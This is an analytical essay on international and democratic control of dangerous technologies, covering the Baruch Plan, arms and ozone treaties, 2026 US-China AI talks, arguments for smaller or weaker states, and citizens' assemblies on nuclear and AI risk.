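In 1946 the United States proposed to place atomic energy under international control. The plan began with a report by a group under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would do research and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, be the sole owner of the technology. Inspectors alone might not know enough to recognise a new threat, but an authority that ran the dangerous plants would have its own experts, and any plant a state built for itself would be a clear warning.

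The report relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the proposal. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon.

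The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should move first. The Americans offered to reduce their arsenal in stages, but only after each stage of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations about control began. Neither side gave way in the following six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and the proposal had failed by early 1947.

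The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners and stopped work on a bomb while the United States still had bombs. If the later stages never came, only the Americans would know how to make one. Soviet leaders could also expect the United States and its allies to outvote them in any UN body. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their main counterweight to the Red Army in return for a promise they could not check inside a closed country.

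Abolishing the veto would have mattered less than one might expect from the argument over it. Even without a veto, other countries would have had to fight the Soviet Union to enforce the rules if it had broken them and refused to back down.

A better offer might also have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they may not have thought agreement possible or desirable. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government that expects a plan to fail can endorse it with little risk and blame the other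 side when it does.

The Soviet Union tested its own nuclear bomb in 1949, after which any authority would have had to disarm two states instead of one. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes its powers as much weaker and its measures against the spread of nuclear weapons as partial.

### When states accept limits

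The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) has been far more successful, and every UN member state has joined it. CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made them, and substitutes were being developed. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to replace them.

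Scientists could partly check compliance without access to factories. In 2018 they reported from air measurements that somebody was making one of the banned chemicals again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The world was lucky that industry did not need CFCs on a far larger scale, because they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Bostrom suggests imagining that it had, with severe and delayed effects on the climate. Governments would then have faced a type 2b threat, in which many small harms add up to a disaster, and a ban would have been much more expensive.

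Nuclear inspections show that states will sometimes accept intrusive checks on weapons too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors account for their nuclear material, while five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Most countries have accepted this unequal bargain, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes that small number partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. It helps that producing bomb fuel usually takes large plants and leaves physical traces.

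Inspectors can still miss things, and finding a violation does not end it. Iraq concealed a large weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American and Russian inspectors checked each other's long-range nuclear forces under New START until 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

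The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme, which according to Jebari and Adler could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. In 1979 an accident released anthrax spores in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish what had happened until the 1990s.

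Negotiators later spent years on an inspection scheme for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections arise because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would have to look very closely to tell the difference, and companies and armies have legitimate reasons to resist that.

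States seem most willing to accept limits when they give up little by complying and can detect cheating before it gives anyone a decisive advantage. It also helps if they would lose a lot by refusing to join. A type 2a technology, which gives governments a strong incentive to attack, is likely to meet neither of the first two conditions, because the weapon is valuable and a successful cheat might win a war before anyone could respond.

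### Where agreement stands in late 2026

Talks on artificial intelligence have so far produced promises with little or no verification. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. But according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also said that because the United States was ahead and meant to stay there, it was "not going to be putting on brakes".

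The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained publicly how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

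The incident channel does not change any of the scores in the payoff table, but it might still help by lowering each government's estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack. If an AI system malfunctioned, its owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered what it did. The promise of human involvement is harder to rely on. From a distance, a weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. The promise would therefore be hard to verify, which makes it more like the Biological Weapons Convention than like agreements backed by nuclear inspections.

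At UN-backed talks in Geneva, countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

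These countries met under a convention whose members decide by consensus. This protects every state from being outvoted on its own security, which Soviet leaders feared in 1946, but it also lets the states that most want the weapons veto any limits. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty against landmines, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty.

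### Would agreement come too late?

Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is obvious to start negotiating. Diplomats need time to explain the problem, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions. One reluctant country can hold up the others for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. As with surveillance, the warning may come too late, especially if people deny the threat or if explaining it would spread dangerous knowledge.

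The historical record gives this argument partial support.

| Starting point | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | 8 months |
| First scientific warning about CFCs and ozone, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Decision to hold UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 | No binding agreement by December 2026 | 13 years so far |

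A frightening event can speed up agreement between states, as the Cuban missile crisis did. The superpowers also signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months of the crisis, although they had been negotiating about tests since the 1950s. But neither agreement required them to give up any warheads, and the world's stockpile kept growing, to about 70,000 in 1986. Bostrom estimates that eliminating all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, so the Cold War powers had reason to disarm to save money as well as to avoid annihilation.

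The Baruch Plan, by contrast, failed over who should disarm first, which more time would not have settled. The United States proposed it only ten months after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what the bomb could do, and about three years before the first Soviet test. Future negotiators may lack that shared knowledge of the danger. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that a new technology may do no visible harm before governments need to control it.

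Bostrom's warning is therefore strongest for an authority able to disarm major powers, and weaker for hotlines and other modest measures, which governments can agree on quickly after a scare. Starting early does not guarantee success, since the Biological Weapons Convention came before most modern genetic engineering and still failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is more encouraging. It bans military bases on the continent and allows its main parties to inspect one another's stations at any time, which they accepted when none of them had much of military value there. Following that example with a new weapon would mean agreeing on inspections before anyone has an advantage to protect, but that is also when negotiators know least about what the inspectors should look for.

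## The case for smaller and weaker states

An authority able to disarm the great powers would have to be stronger than any of them. Some writers think the danger would then come from that authority instead, so they would rather pass power down to smaller political units or leave governments with fewer means of coercion.

These proposals often confuse three properties of a state. Size is its population and wealth. State capacity is the government's ability to carry out its decisions within its territory, and sovereignty is its legal right to make them without answering to a higher authority. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than 100 million people, but its government struggles to control the east of the country. Singapore has about six million people and one of the world's most effective governments. Bavaria has more than twice as many people as Singapore but is not sovereign.

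### Kohr's theory of size

The Austrian-born economist Leopold Kohr, in *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957), blamed war on the size of states. He argued that a state becomes an aggressor when it reaches "critical power", which gives it "immunity from retaliation". Its leaders then believe that no likely combination of opponents can stop them. Kohr thought ideology and character affect only the timing, since confident rulers will think they have reached the threshold sooner than cautious ones. Critical power resembles the "safe first strike" in Bostrom's type 2a, but Bostrom's example depends on a change in technology, while critical power depends mainly on growth.

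Kohr wrote when many people thought Germans were unusually warlike. He counted five German wars in 75 years, compared with 19 French and 21 British. He also cited the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who found that Germany had been at war in 28 per cent of the years he studied and Spain in 67 per cent. The Portuguese, Swedes and Danes, whom Kohr considered the gentlest peoples, had been conquerors when they had the power.

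These figures make it hard to blame war on one nation's character, but they do not show that powerful states always attack. Kohr accepted that the United States had been the strongest country since before the First World War and had hurried to disarm after that war. He replied that Americans had not yet acquired the state of mind that goes with power but one day would, which leaves the timing so open that his theory is very hard to refute.

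His remedy was to break up the great powers. He expected small states to keep fighting wars, but to do little damage. In his example, the Duke of Tyrol goes to war with the Margrave of Bavaria over a stolen horse. One man dies, six are wounded, and the war ends after two weeks with a payment of a hundred thalers. Wars among small states have not always been so harmless. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed millions in the Holy Roman Empire, which was made up of hundreds of small states, partly because Sweden, France and Spain sent armies there.

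Kohr also mentioned an exception that matters more now than it did in 1957. He wrote that Liechtenstein and Switzerland would stay peaceful unless they learned to make atom bombs out of the pebbles in their mountain brooks. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, people make almost exactly that discovery. Kohr's argument works only while destructive power depends on population and wealth, and real weapons have already weakened that link. North Korea has nuclear weapons, although about fifty countries have more people.

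Kohr partly allowed for this by counting technology and organisation towards a society's effective size. But a country could then become dangerously "large" without its population growing, so dividing it once would not be enough.

### Could small states stay small?

Kohr wanted to divide large states into small ones and transfer sovereignty upward to a federation, which would keep them from fighting or merging. The federal government would have to be slightly stronger than its strongest member. Suppose twenty members each have a military strength of 5. A federal force of 6 could overrule any one of them. If instead one member had 50 and the others shared another 50, the federation would need 51, which is more than all the smaller members have between them. Kohr thought this explained why Switzerland and the United States had lasted, and why the United Nations could not succeed while it contained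 great powers.

The calculation assumes that members rebel one at a time. Eleven American states seceded together in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government needed four years of war to bring them back.

Dividing only some of the great powers could also make matters worse. Kohr saw that if only France, Britain, Italy and Germany broke up, countries such as Spain and Poland would become the new great powers, so he divided them too. But his map covers only Europe and, for simplicity, leaves out Russia. By his own theory, a Soviet Union facing small states such as Burgundy, Bavaria and Wales would have had little to fear from them. The first great power to divide would be at the mercy of those that had not, much as each side in the Baruch Plan talks feared having to move first.

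Kohr proposed tricking the great powers into dividing. France might accept twenty votes in a European council instead of one if each of twenty districts elected its own delegate. Power would then gradually move from Paris to the districts. He did not expect this to happen, and answered "No!" in a one-word chapter on the question.

Even if large states did break up, the change might not last. States often change size through periods of expansion and conquest, as Rosa notes in *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations*. Kohr himself expected small states to combine again eventually, though he thought it might take centuries.

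### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is more concerned with how societies distribute power than with how many people they contain. In *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a society in which one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that help Goliaths to grow:

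- Resources that rulers can easily see, steal and store, such as grain.
- Weapons that a small group can monopolise.
- Land that people cannot easily leave.

Kemp argues that such hierarchies reward people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. When one Goliath threatens its neighbours, they often turn to strongmen of their own, and an arms race begins. In his account, centuries of these races produced thermonuclear warheads and autonomous drones. Kohr thought power would corrupt almost anyone who held it, and Kemp adds that the people most eager to dominate are the most likely to get it.

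Part of his evidence is a dataset called Moros, which records how long states lasted. Wismayer says it covers 300 states over five thousand years, while the book's publisher refers to more than 440 "societal lifespans". A state's risk of ending appears to rise for its first 200 years and then stay high.

That finding concerns how long states last, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are while they exist. It also cannot show that hierarchy makes states fragile, because Kemp found dominance hierarchies in all of them and so has no equal societies for comparison. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of the book, notes that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record, as Kemp is aware.

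Kemp also cites the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who surveyed almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 Palaeolithic sites and found only one case of mass conflict. This suggests that war became common only later, perhaps because of hierarchy. But farming and denser settlement also came later, and the skeletal evidence is not enough to separate their effects from those of hierarchy.

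Kemp wants to keep modern society but spread power more widely within it. He says a return to hunting and gathering would require several planet Earths. His proposals include citizen juries and a $10 million limit on personal wealth. A country could adopt both without becoming smaller or less able to enforce its laws.

### Was Somalia better off without a state?

Kemp told Wismayer that people are often "better off stateless". Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and over the next decade, he said from memory, maternal mortality fell by 30 per cent, mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent.

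The phrase and figures closely match those in the economist Peter Leeson's study *Better off stateless* (2007). Leeson compared 18 measures from the last years of Siad Barre's dictatorship with the latest figures available for 2000–05 and found that 14 had improved.

| Measure | 1985–90 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
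| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to water | 29% | 29% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment at all levels | 12.9% | 7.5% |

Kemp's 24 per cent is therefore the fall in infant mortality, not overall mortality. Extreme poverty fell by about 17 percentage points, or 28 per cent of its original level.

Leeson's explanation is that Barre's government did more harm than having no government. It killed and tortured opponents, seized land, and by the end of the 1980s was spending 90 per cent of its recurrent budget on the military and administration. After it fell, clan law and religious courts settled disputes, and private companies provided telephones, transport and most of the electricity. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh likewise found that the economy improved relative to those of other African countries.

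The comparison leaves out the worst years. Civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people soon after the collapse, and Leeson's data end before heavy fighting resumed in 2006. He acknowledges that the figures cannot prove what caused the improvement. Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and the United Nations had provided aid. Infant mortality also fell more in neighbouring Ethiopia, which had a government, than in Somalia (28.5 per cent compared with 24.4 per cent).

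Some of the data are also hard to believe. The share of babies with low birth weight supposedly fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in any rich country.

The figures suggest that a sufficiently bad government can be worse than none. They provide almost no evidence about small states, because what Somalia lost was state capacity. Leeson himself thinks a limited government might serve Somalis better than statelessness.

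Living standards are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. The Islamist group al-Shabaab became powerful in Somalia despite more than a decade of foreign military intervention. It is the most capable extremist organisation in Africa, according to the Modern War Institute's review of Mary Harper's *Everything You Have Told Me Is True*. It has fought with guns and bombs, so most of its victims have lived in the region. A group with the same freedom to operate and a highly contagious pathogen could endanger people everywhere.

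### Will technology weaken states anyway?

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that large nation states belonged to the industrial age, when governments could tax factories because factories could not move, and mass armies gave big countries an advantage. They predicted that once people could earn a living online and keep their wealth as encrypted digital money, governments would struggle to find it and would have to compete for residents. In *The Network State* (2022), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposes that online communities buy land in scattered places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition as states.

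So far this has happened much less than Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. Rich countries collected about a third of their output in tax in the late 1990s, and they still do. Bitcoin payments leave a public record, which helped American investigators seize about $3.6 billion in bitcoin in 2022. Even when strong encryption keeps a government from reading a file, the police can still arrest the file's owner. A government that lost a lot of revenue might still have enough to pay for its cameras and prisons.

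The philosopher Émile Torres is more worried about weapons, and argues in the 2018 chapter *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* that new technologies are giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. People accept a state's authority largely in exchange for protection, so a state that could no longer protect them would lose its purpose. More surveillance might not solve the problem, because the same technologies make it harder for the state to enforce its laws. Torres thinks the only plausible solution is a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

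For decades, governments have had no reliable way to shield their citizens from a large nuclear attack, and their citizens have not abandoned them. This is only a partial precedent, because the threat of retaliation made such an attack unlikely, and that threat would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

The essay *The Buckling World Hypothesis* compares a state's power to a plastic ruler pressed at both ends, with technology as the pressure. Under light pressure, the ruler springs back when someone bends it. Similarly, when technology is modest, a state's power tends to return to a moderate level, because tyrants cannot foresee every revolt and rebels cannot easily destroy the state. Under enough pressure, the ruler buckles one way or the other and stays bent. The essay suggests that past some level of technology, states would either become tyrannies or collapse, and recovery from either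 would be hard.

The essay offers no data for this and concedes that the model may be too deterministic. If the model is roughly right, reformers could not weaken a state slightly and expect it to stay that way. It might keep declining, or its frightened citizens might accept a tyranny.

### Which dangers would fall, and which would rise?

Dividing a state has different effects from reducing its capacity.

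| Danger | Large states divide but still govern well | Governments lose capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a few people cause mass destruction | More governments have to cooperate | Attackers have more places to work undisturbed |
| Type 2a: states have reason to attack | Fewer can afford a devastating war, unless weapons are cheap | Raising armies is harder, but weapons may escape control |
| Type 2b: many small harms add up | Each state has less reason to restrain itself | Limits are harder to enforce |

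The case for dividing states is strongest for type 2a vulnerabilities. A country of five million people could hardly have paid for the Manhattan Project. But nuclear weapons already exist, and dividing the states that own them could leave more governments with warheads. If each of today's nine nuclear states split into three and every successor kept some warheads, the number of pairs of nuclear states that might fight each other would rise from 36 to 351. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads on their territory after the Soviet Union collapsed, but other successor states might refuse.

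For type 2b, dividing countries into smaller states weakens their incentive to act. Suppose a tonne of pollution does $100 of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 10 per cent of the world's people bears $10 of that, so it gains from any measure that prevents a tonne for less than $10. If it splits into ten equal states, each bears only $1 and will reject most of those measures. Kohr's federation could restore the incentive, but only if it had authority over pollution as well as war.

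Protection against Type 1 depends on the least cooperative state. If each of 200 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing to police a dangerous technology, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one refused. With 1,000 governments, at least one refusal would be almost certain. Good policing in one state, such as Singapore, would not make up for another state's refusal.

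### Relying on other countries for defence

Small states may also be unable to produce the most advanced defences themselves. In 2021, during a severe outbreak at home, India halted most exports of Covid vaccines, and many poorer countries had to wait.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI, which is becoming useful for defending computer networks. In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

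Most countries cannot easily build equivalent AI models of their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for them. The danger is not yet acute, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, that even a small country can fix.

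Countries can reduce their dependence by using models that anyone may download and run, but attackers can download them too. By July 2026 one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that countries pool their resources regionally. Pooling would give small states some of the advantages of a large one, but they would have to agree on who controls the shared system and who can cut off a member.

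## The case for democratic control of dangerous technology

Democratic control is a proposal about who should make a state's most dangerous decisions, whatever its size. Both a small state and a world authority can leave those decisions to a handful of people. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that ordinary citizens should choose which catastrophic risks are worth taking, because they would suffer if a catastrophe happened.

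Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of democracy, in which many people who think in different ways have equal power and discuss a question before they vote on it. They want deliberative assemblies to examine proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, such as Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, before governments adopt them. One type is a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen largely by lot who study a question and recommend an answer.

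### The right to decide

The moral argument starts from disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe includes both human extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Many people might welcome the second. A physicist can estimate the chance that an experiment will go wrong, but has no special authority on how much danger the benefits justify. This argument holds even if citizens judge no better than experts.

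Deciding who should vote is harder. A nuclear test that ignited the atmosphere in 1945 would have killed about 2.3 billion people, only 6 per cent of them Americans. A global assembly, which a commentary in Fortune (2023) proposed for AI, would represent these people better, but no government would have to obey it, and people not yet born would still have no vote. A majority vote also doesn't mean that everyone consents, since 51 jurors out of 100 can expose the other 49 to a risk they refused. Refusing a risk can also lead to deaths, for instance by prolonging a war. But leaving the decision to a few officials solves none of these problems and consults even fewer people.

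Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that could kill many of them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. The protection is weaker for foreigners. In a survey experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 per cent of the Americans asked approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers.

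### Do diverse groups judge better?

Cremer and Kemp also claim that democratic groups make fewer mistakes. They rely on Landemore and on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver follows its own rule and stops when it can find no improvement. The best individual solvers tend to use similar rules, so they get stuck in the same places. In a randomly chosen group, someone can often continue from where the others stopped.

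After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carrying radioactive caesium fell on the Cumbrian fells in north-west England. Government scientists expected contamination in sheep to fall within weeks because they relied on studies of clay soils. But the fells are peaty, so the caesium stayed available to plants, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Local farmers could have told the scientists much about the land. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman uses the case to argue that expert advice never reaches policymakers unfiltered.

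It is less clear what randomly chosen citizens would add to a calculation about burning nitrogen. Hong and Page's result also requires everyone to agree on which solutions are better, but people deciding whether a risk is worth taking often disagree about that. The model is therefore a stronger argument for consulting widely on how to make a technology safer than for holding a public vote on whether to build it.

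Landemore also uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 independent voters has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure rises above 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority of 101 will be right just 16 per cent of the time, and a larger group will do even worse.

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, think most voters probably have a less than even chance of being right on many important questions, including existential risk. Learning about politics takes time, and a single vote among millions almost never changes the result, so people have little reason to make the effort. Politicians who want to be re-elected also favour benefits that voters will see soon. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system, and recommend experimenting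 with several.

Their criticism applies less to a citizens' jury than to an election, because each juror has one vote in a hundred, organisers supply the evidence, and nobody stands for re-election. But jurors still depend on whoever chooses the evidence.

### The Trinity jury

Kemp applies the idea to the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. He imagines 100 randomly chosen Americans hearing from experts and deciding whether to go ahead. He told Wismayer they would "almost certainly" have said no. Germany had been defeated, Japan was in his view about to surrender, and physicists had warned that the test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone.

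Jurors would have known that Germany had surrendered in May, but they could not have known how close Japan was to surrendering, which historians still debate. More than 12,000 Americans had just died in the battle of Okinawa, and US forces were preparing to invade Kyushu, one of Japan's main islands, in November. Japanese diplomats were asking Moscow to mediate, but their government had not accepted the Allies' terms.

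The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the heated air would lose energy faster than fusing nitrogen could supply it. A fuller written analysis, finished only in 1946, reached the same conclusion but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

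The best-known figure comes second-hand from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of that size means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. A juror might accept that risk if they thought the bomb would prevent an invasion, or refuse it if they thought the end of humanity much worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

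The surviving evidence about opinion does not favour Kemp. In August 1945 Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities, though by then they knew that the atmosphere had not caught fire. A poll of 150 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory is more informative because it was taken four days before the test. Only 2 per cent wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. The others chose options that involved exploding a bomb, mostly as a demonstration before any full-scale use. However, these scientists were not a random sample of the public, and the poll did not ask about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

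Kemp's near-certainty about the vote is not justified. If 60 per cent of well-informed Americans had opposed the test, a random draw of 100 would have contained a majority against it about 97 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent had opposed it, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. The vote could plausibly have gone against the test if the experts had dwelt on the possible end of all life, or in favour of it if they had called that risk negligible and talked about the invasion.

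A refusal might also have changed less than he suggests. Trinity tested the plutonium design that the United States later used on Nagasaki. The army dropped the simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima untested because its designers were confident enough that it would work. The jury would have needed authority over every atomic explosion to prevent that attack.

### Thermonuclear monarchy

The Trinity jury would have decided once whether to test a new weapon, whereas Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, is concerned with who can use existing ones. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she argues that the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is incompatible with democracy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that many representatives have to argue the case before the country starts killing on a large scale. Conventional wars also need many soldiers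 to cooperate, and they can refuse to fight, while a nuclear attack needs only one order and a few crews. Cremer and Kemp cite Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later.

Defenders of sole authority usually argue that the president must be able to act quickly, since a missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. That is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but a poor reason to let one person start a nuclear war, because a president considering a first strike has time to ask Congress. Since 2016 some members of Congress have proposed a law that would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war, but it has not passed.

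Such a law might also ease the type 2a fear of a rival's first strike, because a public debate would make a surprise attack difficult. The law would reassure a rival only if the rival expected the president and the armed forces to obey it.

### What real assemblies have decided

In 2016, South Australia tried something close to Kemp's jury when its government asked citizens whether the state should store high-level nuclear waste from other countries. *Citizens' Assemblies* (Barry, 2025) reports that 52 people first identified the main issues, and a jury of 350 then met over three weekends. About two-thirds of the jury opposed the plan under any circumstances.

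The discussion was heated. Jurors put red dots on their name tags early on to signal a no, according to Barry's account in the Law Society Journal. The minority wrote its own report, and members of the majority heckled during its presentation. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) records complaints of bias from some jurors. A defender of the process replied that an anti-nuclear campaigner was seeking support for the criticism.

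| Assembly | Who took part | Question | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | 350 residents | Should the state store foreign nuclear waste? | No, by about two to one | The premier neither adopted nor rejected the advice; the plan later died |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 21 people with experience of genetic conditions | Should the government ever consider allowing the editing of human embryos? | Yes, by 17 to 4 | No change in the law over the next three years |
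| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | What should be done about AI? | 20 proposals | Organisers published the proposals as advice |
| European Union, 2026 | About 150 people from all 27 countries | How can democracy be made more resilient, including to AI? | 23 recommendations | The European Commission said they would inform its work |

Compared with South Australia's jury, the British one shows that people who deliberate about a risky technology do not always reject it. But its members had personal reasons to care about treatment, so their vote is a poor guide to what the wider public would have decided.

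The Swiss assembly shows how difficult it is to recruit a representative group. Its organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to give four days. The volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents, and the organisers partly corrected for this when they drew the final 40.

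Those 40 asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI and limits on what AI systems can decide on their own. Their view of AI became more favourable over the course of the assembly. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university, ran the event, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. One proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research at EPFL and other institutions. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but an outside host would have removed doubt about it.

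Researchers can measure the effect of deliberation better with a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise that used one. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

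None of these groups could compel a government to act. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that EU officials thanked the panel warmly in November 2026, but does not report that they promised to adopt any particular recommendation. Counts of successes can also be contentious. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says that France's climate convention of 2019–20 produced 149 proposals and that more than 60 per cent of them are now in policy. However, the convention's members rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

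Ireland used a more effective method by following a citizens' assembly with a binding referendum. The assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters later agreed. A similar vote on a dangerous technology would give an assembly's advice legal force, provided the government could describe the technology in public.

### What the public wants and what it can enforce

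Polls suggest that the public is more cautious than AI developers. Nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, according to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), but they disagree about how to regulate it and whom to trust to do it. In the Swiss survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and only 10 per cent had much trust in technology companies to develop it responsibly.

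The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe or controllable, or should never build it. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and support for stopping might be lower if the questions also mentioned medical advances or Chinese competition.

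Companies sometimes consult the public themselves. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a forum, backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, on AI agents. The companies can ignore what they hear, so the forum is closer to market research than to public control.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

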